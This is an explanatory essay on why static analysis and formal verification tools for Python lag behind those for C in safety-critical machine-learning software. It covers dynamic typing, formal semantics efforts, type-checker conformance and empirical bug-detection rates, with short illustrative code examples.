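# Static analysis and formal verification of Python in safety-critical machine learning, and why tools are scarce

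## What was claimed about Python in 2020, and the terms needed to judge it

Python is a general-purpose programming language, first released in 1991, that most machine-learning developers use. Software is safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill people, as in a flight-control computer or a car's braking system. For decades, engineers in those fields have had two ways to check code besides testing it. Static analysis examines a program's code for errors without running it. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property. Most mature tools for either work on C, C++ and Ada, the traditional languages of embedded software. When companies began to put machine learning into vehicles, they brought in Python too, and safety engineers had to ask how they could check Python code to their usual standard.

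*TIGARS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) is a report on the safety of autonomous road vehicles by a team from Adelard, a London consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, from City, University of London, and from two universities and a company in Japan. It said that Python had "unexpectedly infiltrated the safety-critical domain" through TensorFlow and PyTorch, two libraries for building and training neural networks, yet static analysis and formal verification for the language were "almost non-existent". A few paragraphs later it made the stronger claim that nothing existed beyond simple linters, which are programs that scan source text for suspicious patterns and breaches of style without working out what the code will do.

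They offered three reasons. First, safety engineers discourage dynamically and weakly typed languages because programs in them are prone to type faults, such as adding a number to a piece of text. Second, nobody used Python in critical systems, so nobody had an incentive to invent formal analyses for it. Third, dynamically typed programs are much harder to analyse, because a tool needs a control-flow graph (a map of which statement can run after which) and a data-flow graph (a map of where each value comes from), and both are easier to derive from C or C++. The first two reasons reinforce each other, and money or regulation could in principle change that, but neither would make the graphs easier to derive.

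The first recommendation was that researchers should create formally based analyses for Python and for dynamically typed languages in general. The second was that, where such tools are missing, organisations should consider rewriting any deployed safety-critical software in a verifiable language.

These claims rested more on argument and citation than on testing. The only experiment with a tool in that chapter covered C and C++ code, in the image-recognition program YOLO. For Python, Bloomfield and colleagues cited two attempts to define the language's meaning formally. They also cited Mypy, a type checker, which does more than a linter. It compares Python code with optional notes about types before the code runs.

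Two other publications make the same point, and both are connected to Adelard. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance for engineers of autonomous systems on the University of York's website, repeats the claim and its reasons almost word for word, apart from writing "linear" for "linter". Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan wrote both this guidance and the TIGARS chapter. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a long report on how AI developers can support claims about their systems, is milder. It names linters and type checkers as the main static analysis tools available for Python, and calls for immediate work on the gap. Khlaaf co-wrote this report too, so the three documents amount to a single judgement.

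### What an analyser can promise

A three-line function is enough to show what these tools do and where they fall short. It gives a weight to a sensor reading according to the distance `d` of the object:

```python
def weight(d):
    spread = d * d + 1
    return 100 / spread
```

A division by zero would stop the program. If `d` is a whole number, its square is at least 0, so `spread` is at least 1 and the division is safe. A linter reports nothing here. It would also report nothing if a typo turned the plus into a minus, although `weight(1)` would then divide by zero. Tests with 0, 5 and 10 would miss that error too.

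A simple analyser that models the meaning of the code keeps, for each variable, only the lowest and highest value it might hold. With no information about `d`, it starts with the range from minus infinity to plus infinity. It multiplies that range by itself as though the two factors were unrelated, gets the same range back, and adds 1. The result still includes zero, so the analyser reports a possible division by zero. The report is correct for the version with the minus sign, but for the version with the plus sign it is a false alarm, meaning a reported error that cannot occur when the program runs.

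A special rule for squares would prevent this false alarm. More generally, richer descriptions of the possible values remove false alarms but require more computation, as Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*. Aircraft makers use Astrée, a C code analyser that combines over forty kinds of description. It can analyse programs of a few million lines and raises very few false alarms.

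An analysis is sound if, under stated assumptions, it misses no error of the kind it looks for. The range analyser is sound for whole numbers, even though it raises a false alarm, but the linter is not sound. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, rules out a tool that misses no errors, raises no false alarms and needs no help for programs in general. Urban and Miné explain that a sound tool must therefore compromise. It may need manual assistance, accept only some programs, raise false alarms, or sometimes fail to finish.

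Formal verification in its fuller form starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For `weight`, the specification might be that the result lies between 0 and 100 for every whole number `d`. The tool must then prove this for infinitely many inputs. Static analysis overlaps with formal verification, since a sound analyser that finds no possible division by zero has also proved a property, one that its designer built in.

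A proof that holds "under stated assumptions" can be wrong about the running program if those assumptions are false. Suppose the specification demands a result greater than zero. A verifier that treats Python's numbers as exact real numbers will prove that this holds, but CPython, the reference implementation, returns exactly 0.0 for `weight(10**200)` because the true quotient is too small for a floating-point number to hold. Urban and Miné list idealised arithmetic among the common limits on soundness, and hold that a verification tool must state such limits. TIGARS says that Python's design prevents overflow and underflow, which is true of its integers because they grow without limit, but its floating-point numbers underflow just as they do in C.

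### Dynamic typing and strong typing

The argument that `weight` is safe depends on `d` being a whole number, but nothing in the function requires that. In a statically typed language such as Java, the type of a variable is fixed before the program runs, and the compiler rejects a program that puts text into an integer variable. Python is dynamically typed, so types belong to values at run time, and a variable may hold values of different types. In the short textbook chapter *Strong vs weak, dynamic vs static*, Cafiero (2025) shows a variable that holds the number 1 on one line and a sentence a few lines later, and Python raises no error.

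A caller can therefore pass `weight` a list, a piece of text or a complex number. The complex number `1j`, Python's notation for the imaginary unit, invalidates the proof because its square is −1, which makes `spread` 0 and causes the division to fail. The programmer can add the type annotation `d: int` in the first line, but the interpreter does not enforce it. An analyser has to work out what `d` may be before it can conclude anything about the division, and that depends on every call to the function in the program.

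Whether a language is strongly or weakly typed is a separate question. Roughly, a strongly typed language rejects operations on values of mismatched types, while a weakly typed one converts the values implicitly. Cafiero warns that neither term has a precise definition and that calling Python weakly typed is a common mistake, since Python stops most type errors at run time and makes very few implicit conversions. The call `weight("3")` ends in an error in Python, whereas the same function in JavaScript would convert the text to the number 3 and return 10.

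TIGARS explains safety engineers' distrust with the phrase "dynamically and weakly typed", but only "dynamically" fits Python. The difference has some bearing on safety, because a type fault in Python usually raises an exception, which halts the program at that line unless other code catches it, whereas a weakly typed program may carry on with a wrong number. An exception in the middle of a braking decision is still a failure, but it gives the designer of an analyser something definite to look for.

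### Where Python sits in a machine-learning system

Developers of a car that brakes for pedestrians begin with recorded images. Python scripts collect the images, discard the damaged ones, resize the rest and attach labels. Urban and Miné call the software of this stage the most fragile in the chain. It relies on unstated assumptions about the data, and developers often regard it as throwaway glue code and test it poorly. A script that attaches each label to the wrong image can run without crashing. The resulting network is worse but still gives plausible answers, which don't reveal the error in the script.

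During training, a Python program defines the network's layers, feeds the network batches of images and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Most of the arithmetic happens in native extensions, compiled code (usually C or C++) that Python programs call as a library. An analyser that reads only Python can detect the call but needs a separate description of what the called code does. After training, developers may export the model, using another Python program to convert the network into a fixed graph of operations that runs without Python.

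The remaining software runs in the car. Inference, the running of the trained network on new images, may use the exported graph inside a C++ program or go through Python. Control logic is the ordinary code around inference that reads the camera, prepares each image, compares the network's confidence with a threshold and decides whether to brake. A fault in the control logic affects the car's behavior immediately, while a fault in data preparation or training affects it indirectly, through the network's weights.

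How much Python gets as far as the vehicle is harder to establish. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) presents a survey with 97 respondents, who could name several languages:

| Language | Used during development | Used in deployed code |
|---|---|---|
| C | 42 | 35 |
| C++ | 32 | 29 |
| Python | 24 | 16 |
| MATLAB | 25 | 6 |

Python is used less in the field than in the laboratory, though the drop is far smaller than MATLAB's. The survey counts mentions of a language, so the sixteen responses may cover anything from a logging script to a steering controller. In at least one driver-assistance system, comma.ai's openpilot, Python 3 code handled the driving decisions and C code handled communication with the car's hardware, according to DESOSA, a 2020 student study of software architecture.

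None of this code is the trained network. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the design of such a system determines how it learns, not what it learns, so an analyst cannot tell from the source code how the network will behave. Researchers who verify networks take the finished weights as given and prove statements about the function those weights define. One much-studied property is pointwise robustness, which holds when the network assigns the same label to every input within a set distance of a given one. Urban and Miné found in their review that most formal methods for machine learning address trained models, and only a few address the data preparation and training that come before.

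Neither kind of proof can replace the other. A network that has been proved robust will still misclassify what is in the street if the Python code that feeds it swaps the red and blue channels of each image. Likewise, a control program with no run-time errors will still act on the output of a network that misses a pedestrian. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a robotics system in which a "not a number" value, the usual result of undefined arithmetic, could cause uncontrolled acceleration. That fault was in supporting software, and code analysis can catch faults of that sort. Their complaint about missing Python tools concerns this code around the network.

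### Research prototypes and industrial tools

The claim was too strong as a statement about research, even when it appeared. Two years earlier, *Static Value Analysis of Python Programs by Abstract Interpretation* (Fromherz, Ouadjaout and Miné, 2018) had presented an analyser that soundly detects uncaught exceptions in a subset of Python. Also in 2018, Nagini, a verifier for Python code with type annotations and specifications, was already proving properties that no linter could. *A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI* (2021) describes Python tools, including formal verification methods, as plentiful in both industry and academia. It presents dynamic typing as both an obstacle to building such tools and a reason to build them.

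For a safety engineer with a product to approve, though, the TIGARS account was close to the truth. Fromherz and colleagues felt that static analysis researchers had largely neglected Python, and they conceded that scarce support for built-in functions and libraries severely limited their prototype on realistic code. Machine-learning programs consist largely of library calls. Python also had no equivalent of Astrée, which could soundly and automatically check a whole industrial C program and had a record of use in aircraft certification. Brundage and colleagues' milder statement that linters and type checkers were the main tools available describes that engineer's position fairly well.

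Research has advanced since then, but the same gap between proof and product remains. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (Lwin, 2026) describes VeriPy, which uses the proof systems Dafny and Lean to check annotated Python components, including a 94-line routine from PyTorch. Nobody has yet proved that VeriPy's translation from Python into those systems is sound.

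## Why Python's behaviour is hard to read from its source code

The third reason Bloomfield and colleagues gave for the shortage of tools was that control-flow and data-flow graphs are harder to derive for dynamically typed programs. Call graphs, which show which functions can call which others, are also harder to derive. Most of this information is clear from the source code of a typical C program, but in Python the source code leaves much undetermined, even for a function that only adds two values.

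### One addition in two languages

Here is the function in C, followed by its Python counterpart:

```c
int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }
```

```python
def f(a, b): return a + b
```

In C, the declarations determine what the plus sign means. The compiler turns it into an integer addition, so the control-flow graph has a single step, the function calls nothing, and the result depends only on `a` and `b`. The only possible fault is a sum too large for an `int`, for which the C standard defines no behaviour.

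In Python, the plus sign starts a search for a method. Any class can supply its own addition method, with any code in it, and for that reason Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné (2020), in *Static Type Analysis by Abstract Interpretation of Python Programs*, call the effect of this very function unpredictable. Köhl (2021), in *An Executable Structural Operational Formal Semantics for Python*, sets out the steps of the search:

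1. The interpreter looks for a method called `__add__` on the left operand. If there is one, the interpreter calls it with both operands.
2. If the method returns anything except the special value `NotImplemented`, that is the result.
3. Otherwise the interpreter looks for a method called `__radd__` on the right operand and calls it with the operands swapped.
4. If that method is missing or also returns `NotImplemented`, the interpreter raises a `TypeError`.

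If `f(a, b)` returns `a + b`, the call `f(2, 3)` uses only the integer addition method. With `f(2, 0.5)`, that method returns `NotImplemented`, so the interpreter calls the `__radd__` method for floating-point numbers, which returns 2.5. If `b` is instead an image stored as an array in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, the interpreter calls the array's `__radd__`, which runs compiled C code that adds 2 to every pixel. The call `f(2, "3")` raises a `TypeError`. CPython normally tries the addition method of `a` first, but if the class of `b` is a subclass of the class of `a` and has its own version of `__radd__`, that method runs first.

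Until an analyser can rule some of them out, the call graph for this one line has an edge to every `__add__` and `__radd__` method in the program and its libraries. Each of those methods may raise an exception, change a global variable or call further functions. To rule methods out, the analyser needs the types of the operands, and those depend on control flow:

```python
x = 3 if calibrated else Reading(3)
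y = x + 1
```

The second line either adds two integers or runs `Reading.__add__`, depending on which branch supplied `x`. If `Reading.__add__` also stores a string in a global variable called `scale`, which used to hold a number, any later addition involving `scale` may call a different method, which may change other variables in turn. The analyser therefore has to work out types and control flow together, because each depends on the other.

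An analyser can solve this by inferring types and control flow together. It starts at the program's entry point, follows every call that the known types allow, adds any new types those calls produce, and repeats until nothing changes. Monat and colleagues designed their analyser, Mopsa, to work this way. Unlike a C compiler, which can check `add` without seeing its callers, such an analyser can't examine a function in isolation, because it needs the argument types to determine the control flow inside.

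The same difficulty affects tools that rely on a solver, a program that checks whether any values make a logical formula true. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a C verifier that its developers extended to Python, explains that translating a program into formulas is ill-defined without type information. The Python version therefore infers types before it builds the formulas. Where a type stays ambiguous, the tool either rejects or approximates that path through the program.

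### Other features that hide the graphs

Python programs can test types while they run, and choose what to do next accordingly:

```python
if isinstance(p, str): path = p
else: path = p.fspath()
```

The control-flow graph has two branches here, and an analyser has to keep a different set of types for `p` in each. If it merged them, it would raise a false alarm, reporting that text has no `fspath` method. Monat and colleagues use a longer version of this example from the standard library, and note that a typical Python programmer might leave out the tests and just call `p.fspath()`. The requirement that `p` must have such a method is then not written anywhere in the source code.

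Objects can also gain attributes after the program has created them:

```python
car.speed = 30
setattr(car, name, 30)
```

A C structure has a fixed list of fields, but a Python object normally acquires the attribute `speed` when a statement such as `car.speed = 10` runs. Whether `car.speed` exists later therefore depends on the path the program took. A statement such as `setattr(car, name, 10)` is harder to analyse because the attribute's name is the value of a variable. *Value and Allocation Sensitivity in Static Python Analyses* (Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné, 2020) handles a computed name soundly by allowing for every possible name, which makes the analysis less precise about all the object's attributes.

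Classes are values too, so a program can pick one at run time:

```python
Sensor = Lidar if night else Camera
reading = Sensor().read()
```

To find which `read` method runs, an analyser has to trace the class through the program as it would trace a number. The source may not contain a `class` statement for that class. *Python: The Full Monty* (Politz, Martinez and colleagues, 2013) explains that Python's `class` statement is shorthand for a call to the built-in function `type`, which takes a name, a list of parent classes and a dictionary of contents. A program can make that call directly, with a dictionary it has just read from a file.

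Monkey-patching means replacing part of an existing class or module while the program runs:

```python
Brake.apply = log_only
brake.apply()
```

After the first line runs, calling `apply` on an ordinary `Brake` object writes to a log instead of braking. That assignment may be in another file, or in a library that the programmer imported for another purpose. An engineer who reads the definition of `Brake` will see a correct `apply` method, but the program never runs it.

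With a dynamic import, the program chooses at run time which file of code to load:

```python
driver = importlib.import_module(config["driver"])
driver.start()
```

Here the call graph depends on the contents of a configuration file. An analyser can still do useful work if an engineer supplies that file and promises not to change it, since the import then has only one target. The built-in function `eval` removes even that possibility in many programs, because it runs text as code:

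```python
rule = input()
limit = eval(rule)
```

If a program contains `limit = eval(input())`, the code that computes `limit` does not exist until someone types it. Monat and colleagues do not support `eval` in their analyser, though they did not encounter it in their test programs.

Exceptions cause trouble of a more ordinary kind, because Python programmers use them for events that are not faults:

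```python
try: frame = cache[key]
except KeyError: frame = load(key)
```

A missing key is expected here, and the second line handles it in the normal way. For every operation that might raise an exception, an analyser must add an edge in the control-flow graph to the handler that would catch it, which may be several function calls away. The analyser also cannot reject programs that contain type errors, as the compiler of a statically typed language would, because a program may raise a `TypeError` and recover from it on purpose.

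Even programs that use none of these features can mislead a tool. Huber, Perera and Orchard (2026), in *Python Code Generation for Isabelle/HOL*, give an example of late binding, which takes two lines when compressed:

```python
x = 1; f = lambda: x
x = 2; print(f())
```

The program prints 2 because the function `f` looks up `x` when it runs, not when the program creates it. Politz and colleagues tried an eight-line program in which a function's parameter and a class variable had the same name. When they asked PyCharm, a commercial Python editor, to rename the parameter, it also renamed the class variable but missed one of its uses, which broke the program. All the editors they tested had trouble with this program.

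Some of these obstacles are more serious than others. Monat and colleagues' analyser soundly handles redefined operators and added or removed attributes, and it also follows type tests and exceptions. Analysing these features takes computing time and causes false alarms. `eval` on unknown text is a more serious obstacle because there is no code to analyse, so a sound analyser must assume that anything may happen.

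### A language defined by its interpreter

An analyser is sound only relative to a description of how the language behaves. Although C's international standard is written in prose rather than mathematics, it specifies what every conforming compiler must do and where compilers may differ. Python has a reference manual, but where the manual is incomplete or wrong, CPython's behaviour defines the language.

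Köhl found the manual incomplete, often vague, and in one place false. It states that `x < y` calls the method `x.__lt__(y)`, but in some cases the interpreter does not call that method, and in others it does more than call it. He had to read CPython's source code to find out what happens. Politz and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that a mathematical definition of Python matches the real language, because Python has no formal specification. They can only run test programs and compare the results. A soundness proof for a Python analyser therefore applies only to its designers' model of Python and does not rule out errors in that model.

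One alternative is to analyse bytecode, the simpler instructions into which CPython translates a program before running it. Bytecode has fewer constructs than source code, but CPython's developers change it from release to release. *CPyGraph* (2026) describes an analyser with separate adapters for versions 3.10 to 3.14. Version 3.10 has a dedicated instruction for entering a `with` block, which sets up a resource and cleans it up afterwards, whereas version 3.14 looks up two methods and then makes a call, though the programmer sees the same behaviour. Such changes add maintenance work for the tool's developers but don't make the language more ambiguous.

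For most of Python's history, CPython had a global lock that let only one thread, a part of a program that runs concurrently with others, execute Python code at a time. Threaded programs were still hard to analyse, because two threads that each run `count += 1` can lose an update if one reads the old value before the other has written the new one. But developers of native extensions relied on the lock to protect their own data.

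Since version 3.13, released in 2024, CPython has also had a free-threaded build, which can run threads in parallel without the global lock. Finer-grained locks keep built-in lists and dictionaries intact. By default, CPython switches the global lock back on if the program imports an extension that is not marked as safe without it. An analyser that relied on the lock to rule out simultaneous access to an extension's data now has to account for which build will run the program and whether those markings are correct. Köhl defines Python's execution in small steps, which could in principle alternate between threads, but his rules are deterministic. Monat and colleagues' analysis does not support Python's asynchronous operators, which let tasks take turns within one thread.

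### Attempts to define Python mathematically

A formal semantics defines mathematically what each construct in a language does. Work on one for Python began late. Smeding (2008), in *documenting formal operational semantics of Python*, told the Python mailing list that an extensive search had found no formal model. Smeding (2009), in *An executable operational semantics for Python*, then announced a semantics for a subset of Python 2.5. It also served as a working interpreter, and Smeding checked it with 134 hand-written tests. James Ranson had written a semantics in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL in 2008, according to the references of *An Enumerative Embedding of the Python Type System in ACL2s* (2025), but Politz and colleagues knew only of Smeding's work when they published their own semantics in 2013.

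Politz and colleagues defined a small core language called λπ (lambda-pi) and wrote a translator that turns ordinary Python into it. Operators become method calls, and class statements become calls to `type`. They adapted 205 of CPython's own tests and got the same results as CPython on all of them. They left out `exec`, which runs text as code, along with native libraries, imports that copy every name from a module, and metaclasses, which let a programmer change how Python creates classes.

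One gap comes from a minor feature, the built-in function `locals`, which returns a dictionary of the variables in the function that calls it. The translator can handle a direct call to `locals`, but a program can also pass `locals` to another function, which can call it under a different name. To cover this case, the translator would have to treat every call as a possible call to `locals` unless it could prove otherwise.

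Also in 2013, Dwight Guth defined a large part of Python 3.3 in K, a framework for writing language definitions and deriving tools from them. Köhl judged it the most complete of the definitions he compared, but he couldn't run it because the version of K it needed was no longer available, and neither Guth nor K's developers could help him recover it.

Köhl's definition covers a fragment of Python 3.7 in 98 rules. He tried it on 536 tests, nearly all from Guth and from Politz and colleagues. It passed 293, failed 4 and did not support the other 239. The λπ definition passed 329 of the same tests but failed 29. Most of the tests Köhl's definition did not support used constructs he had left out, such as `import` and the shorthand `x += 1`, and the rest needed built-in functions he had not fully defined. He expected that filling most of these gaps would take more effort but no new ideas. The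 unsupported tests are therefore weak evidence that Python is inherently hard to define, and better evidence that defining it takes a lot of work. Guth's definition shows how easily such work is lost when nobody maintains it.

Later projects have tended to be smaller or more specialised. Karkour and Reis (2023) formalised part of CPython's bytecode in F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs. Olivier Melançon, Marc Feeley and Manuel Serrano presented an executable semantics meant for building faster Python compilers at SPLASH 2023, a programming languages conference. Formal Land, a verification company, applied its translator from Python to the proof assistant Rocq to a Python implementation of the Ethereum blockchain's virtual machine, but lists the project as unfinished and paused.

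In Pyrefly's *FwPython, Part 1* (2026), a developer of the type checker describes a miniature language in the proof assistant Lean. FwPython has nine kinds of expression and keeps classes, multiple inheritance and type tests, but it has no modules, no data attributes and no way to change an object after it is created. The developer warns that a proof about FwPython "is not automatically a proof about Python". *PastaLean* (2026) translates Python programs into Lean. Huber and colleagues instead generate Python from programs already proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. Most of their output falls within PurePy, a subset without side effects that its designers intend to give a formal semantics. Nobody has yet proved their translation correct, and they observe that very few proof tools cover Python.

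### Why C analysers succeeded

Rice's theorem applies to C as well as Python, so no tool can decide every question about the behaviour of programs in either language. C source code can also be hard to analyse. A call through a function pointer, a variable that holds the address of a function, doesn't show which function will run, and the same is true of a Python method call. Two C pointers may also refer to the same memory, in which case an assignment through one changes what the program reads through the other.

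Python is easier to analyse than C with respect to undefined behaviour. If a C program writes past the end of an array, it may silently overwrite another variable, after which the analyser's conclusions about the program may no longer hold. Python checks the index and raises an `IndexError` if it is out of range, so the analyser can determine where control goes next. This advantage is lost when the program calls a native extension, where the same memory errors can occur as in C.

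Soundness alone is easy to achieve in either language. A tool that reported a possible error at every `+` would never miss a faulty addition, but nobody would use it. Dynamic features make it harder to achieve precision, which means not flagging correct code. The theory supports Bloomfield and colleagues on this point, because a Python analyser must usually track more facts about a larger part of the program to keep false alarms to the same number. A sound and usable analyser may still be possible.

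Designers of C analysers kept the task manageable by excluding part of the language. Monat and colleagues note that Astrée is sound for C programs without recursion, code loaded at run time, or `longjmp`, which jumps out of one function and back into an earlier one. Developers of critical embedded software also avoid complex control flow and dynamic memory allocation. Mopsa's restrictions look similar, as it excludes recursion, `eval`, metaclasses, asynchronous operators and `super`, which refers to a parent class. It flags each use of these so an engineer can see where the guarantee doesn't hold.

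Python without `eval` is still harder to analyse than C without recursion and `longjmp`, because C's declared types fix the meaning of every plus sign. In Python, the meaning of `a + b` still depends on the types that `a` and `b` have at run time. A subset of Python that is as easy to analyse as embedded C would have to restrict types too.

Engineers at Instagram have built a restricted form of Python called Static Python (Lu, Greenman et al., 2022). It enforces type annotations, partly through checks at run time, and uses the types to make programs faster. Only classes that are defined at the top level of a file and have at most one parent class benefit. Instagram used these types in hundreds of its web server's thousands of modules, and servers at full load handled 3.7% more requests. When Lu and colleagues modelled the core of the language formally, they found 21 significant issues in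 the implementation, five of which made the type system unsound. Programmers can evidently use a restricted Python on a large commercial system, though Instagram's purpose was speed, and a web server is not safety-critical.

A stricter subset comes from Ethereum, whose developers wrote part of the blockchain's specification in Python. *Towards formal semantics of the beacon chain's pyspec* proposes to ban recursion, concurrency, assignments to global variables and floating-point arithmetic, and to require that a tool can infer every type unambiguously. These restrictions suit the existing specification, but the ban on floating-point arithmetic would be impractical for machine learning, since a network's weights are usually floating-point numbers.

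## How Python is written in practice: types, dynamic features and call graphs

The more ordinary programs depend on `eval` or monkey-patching, the harder it is for a project to ban them. Researchers often can't tell from source code how much programs depend on these features, so they have recorded what programs do as they run.

### Dynamic features in running programs

Holkner and Harland (2009), in *Evaluating the dynamic behaviour of Python applications*, measured the dynamic behaviour of 24 production-stage open-source programs, including arcade games, desktop applications and batch programs. Most of the dynamic activity occurred during start-up, but they could not entirely discount what came later. If a program imported modules and altered classes only during start-up, an analyser could take a snapshot at the end of that phase and treat the classes as fixed from then on. A sound analysis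 can't assume this, because replacing even one method after start-up would invalidate what the tool had concluded from the snapshot.

In a larger study of types, *Measuring Polymorphism in Python Programs*, Åkerblom and Wrigstad altered CPython to log every method call and ran 36 open-source programs a total of 522 times. The logs covered more than 7 million call sites, the places in the code where a program calls a method. A call site is monomorphic if it always calls the method on objects of the same type, and megamorphic if it calls the method on objects of six or more types over the runs.

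The programs were largely monomorphic, though most had a few megamorphic call sites. This should make analysis easier because, although `a + b` could in principle run any addition method in the program, most such lines probably run only one. Call sites with several types appeared both during and after start-up, in libraries as well as in the programs' own code.

A runtime log records only the types that occurred during the logged runs, but an analyser has to rule out all the others. Åkerblom and Wrigstad also left programs that used C extensions or needed special hardware out of their sample, which excludes anything built on NumPy and most software that controls equipment.

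Earlier studies found that features such as `eval` and changes to existing classes were rare but not negligible. Yun Peng and colleagues later counted uses of 22 language features in 35 popular projects totalling 4.3 million lines of code. According to *Exploring Code Style Transfer with Neural Networks* (2022), the five most used were inheritance, decorators, keyword arguments, `for` loops and nested classes. All five are easier to analyse than `eval`, although decorators obscure which code will run, because a decorator takes a function and returns a replacement for it.

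These games and desktop programs weren't written to a safety standard, so the studies can't show how often safety-critical Python would use such features. A team writing a braking controller can ban `eval` and use a linter to find it. The measurements suggest that the team would lose little by banning it in its own code, but it has less control over the libraries it imports.

### Annotations and the type `Any`

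If a variable only ever holds one type, a programmer can annotate it with that type, using a standard notation that Python has had since version 3.5. The notation follows gradual typing, in which programmers annotate as much or as little of a program as they like. A special type called `Any` links the annotated and unannotated parts. A type checker accepts any value where `Any` is expected, and accepts an `Any` value where a specific type is expected. *Typify* (2026) notes that checkers often assume `Any` where an annotation is missing.

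The following program passes both Mypy and Pyright, a checker from Microsoft:

```python
import json

def stopping_distance(speed: int) -> float:
    return speed * speed / 15

message = json.loads('{"speed": "20"}')
print(stopping_distance(message["speed"]))
```

The function `json.loads` turns text into Python values. Its result depends on the text, so its annotation gives the result type as `Any`, and the checker accepts `message["speed"]` as an integer. But the quotation marks around 20 make it text, and Python raises a `TypeError` when it tries to multiply text by text. Returning `speed + speed` would be worse, because Python would join the two pieces of text and return "2020" without any error.

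In the original theory of gradual typing, the language adds a run-time check wherever an `Any` value enters annotated code. Python adds no such checks, so a passing type check means only that the checker found no conflict among the known types. By default, Mypy does not check the body of a function that has no annotations, so a largely unannotated program can pass easily. Some of the rules are also deliberately loose. Lu and colleagues note that Mypy and other checkers let a subclass narrow the type of an attribute, say from any number to an integer. Code written for the parent class can then store 0.5 in the subclass's attribute without the checker reporting an error. Even a perfect type check would not detect a division by zero, because zero is a valid integer.

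Programmers sometimes use `Any` because no more exact annotation is practical. *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (2025), an unfinished study of 221 GitHub projects that use Mypy, identifies eight patterns in how programmers use `Any`. Its opening example is a function that takes a class, adds a method to it and returns the altered class. Code like this is also hard for other tools to analyse, so a verifier may often have difficulty with the same code that a type checker leaves unchecked.

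### How much code carries annotations

Type annotations were rare at first. In March 2019, Ingkarat Rak-amnouykit and colleagues found them in 3.78% of 70,826 GitHub repositories, and two years later Di Grazia and Pradel found them in about 7% of 9,655 projects. Asare and Nadi (2026) cite both results in *How do third-party Python libraries use type annotations?* and report that 83.39% of 11,021 libraries on PyPI, Python's public package index, had at least one annotation. Some of the increase must come from the change of sample, because the earlier studies included personal and toy projects.

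But a single annotation gives a type checker little information. Among the libraries that had any, the median library annotated 19.68% of its functions. In *Type Hints in Python Libraries and Frameworks*, Magalhães, Petrillo and Montandon (2026) studied 152 popular libraries and found that the median library annotated 13.6% of its parameters, return values and variables combined. In the 86 libraries that annotated at least 10% of these, the medians were 45.8% for parameters, 35.9% for return values and 6.3% for variables. The low figure for variables matters least because a checker can usually infer a variable's type from the value assigned to it.

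The two studies differ on which functions programmers annotate first. Magalhães and colleagues conclude that annotations mainly describe a library's interface to its users, because parameters and return values have far more annotations than variables do. But they did not separate public functions, which a library's users call, from private ones, which only the library itself calls. Asare and Nadi did, and found that programmers favoured private functions in 63.35% of libraries. This makes programs that rely on such libraries harder to check, because those programs call the public functions.

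### Disagreements between checkers

Rak-amnouykit and colleagues also ran Mypy on the 2,678 annotated repositories, and only 15% passed. In a review of their paper, *Python 3 Types in the Wild*, Wilson (2022) suggests that false alarms may explain part of this, because Mypy is very conservative. The paper does report false alarms, along with many useful errors. Rak-amnouykit and colleagues also ran Pytype, a checker from Google, which in many cases flagged different errors because the two tools in effect implemented different type systems.

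Python's typing community has since collected the rules in one specification, with a shared set of conformance tests. Each test file marks the lines where a checker should report an error, and a checker passes if it reports errors on those lines and no others. Pyrefly's *Python Type Checker Comparison* gives the results for early March 2026:

| Checker | Tests fully passed, out of 139 |
|---|---|
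| Pyright | 136 |
| Zuban | 134 |
| Pyrefly | 122 |
| Mypy | 81 |
| ty | 74 |

Pyrefly's own developers wrote the comparison, but they took the counts from a public dashboard. Some of the scores have probably changed since. Pyrefly reached its first stable version in May, while Astral's *ty 0.0.94* (2026), released in late October, was still labelled beta.

Pyright's 98% measures agreement with the specification and is a poor guide to how many faults it would find in a real program. The tests mostly cover annotated code. They do not cover how a checker infers missing types, and they only partly cover how it narrows a type after a check such as `isinstance`. Checkers still differ on real code. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *ty* page describes a trial on Rich, a library for formatting text in a terminal, in which ty reported 49 errors and Pyrefly 20. Most of the gap came from how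 each treats comments that tell a checker to ignore a line, but each tool also found real bugs that the other missed.

Type checkers can also all make the same mistake. The *PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit Recap* (bernat.tech, 2026) includes a nine-line program that runs correctly, though Mypy, Pyright, Pyre, Pyrefly and ty all reject it. In the program, a function picks one of two values at random. The checkers accept the call if the program supplies both values at once, but if it supplies `None` first and the number 2 later, they infer too early that both values must be `None` and report a false error.

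### How many real bugs a type checker would catch

Khan, Chen and colleagues drew a random sample of 400 fixed bug reports from 210 GitHub projects for *An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects* (2021). For each bug, they took the code from just before the fix and added type annotations around the faulty lines until Mypy reported an error or they judged that it never would. They counted a bug as caught only if the same annotations produced no error in the repaired code.

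Mypy could catch 43 of the 400 reported issues, or 10.75%. However, 181 of these issues concerned improvements to a program or changes in its environment rather than faults. Mypy could catch 33 of the remaining 219, or 15%. Catching a bug required adding six annotations on average.

The largest group of caught bugs, 14 of the 43, came from code that did not allow for `None`, Python's value for "nothing". One was in a program that tracks the origins of brain-imaging files. A database search that found no match returned `None`, and the program passed this to a function that expected a dictionary. Once an annotation states that the search may return `None`, Mypy reports the call. Fixing the bugs it missed typically meant changing a value or adding behaviour that the specification called for.

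Khan and colleagues regard 15% as a lower bound, because these bugs had already survived review and testing, which would have removed many simple type errors. But they knew where each bug was and could put annotations in exactly the right place, an advantage the original programmers did not have. A quarter of the sample came from one project, Ansible, which automates server configuration.

*The Power of Types* (2024) reports similar rates, with Pytype catching about 15% of the bugs in annotated programs and Mypy about 18%. Asare and Nadi also cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which three checkers detected 14 of 40 bugs before annotation and 29 after it. These proportions are much higher, and the increase after annotation shows how much a checker depends on annotations.

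Safety engineers' first objection to Python was that programs in languages like it are prone to type faults. According to Khan and colleagues' figures, about one bug in seven is a type fault that Mypy can catch. That is enough to make type checking worthwhile, but most of the remaining bugs need another method.

### Enforcing types at run time

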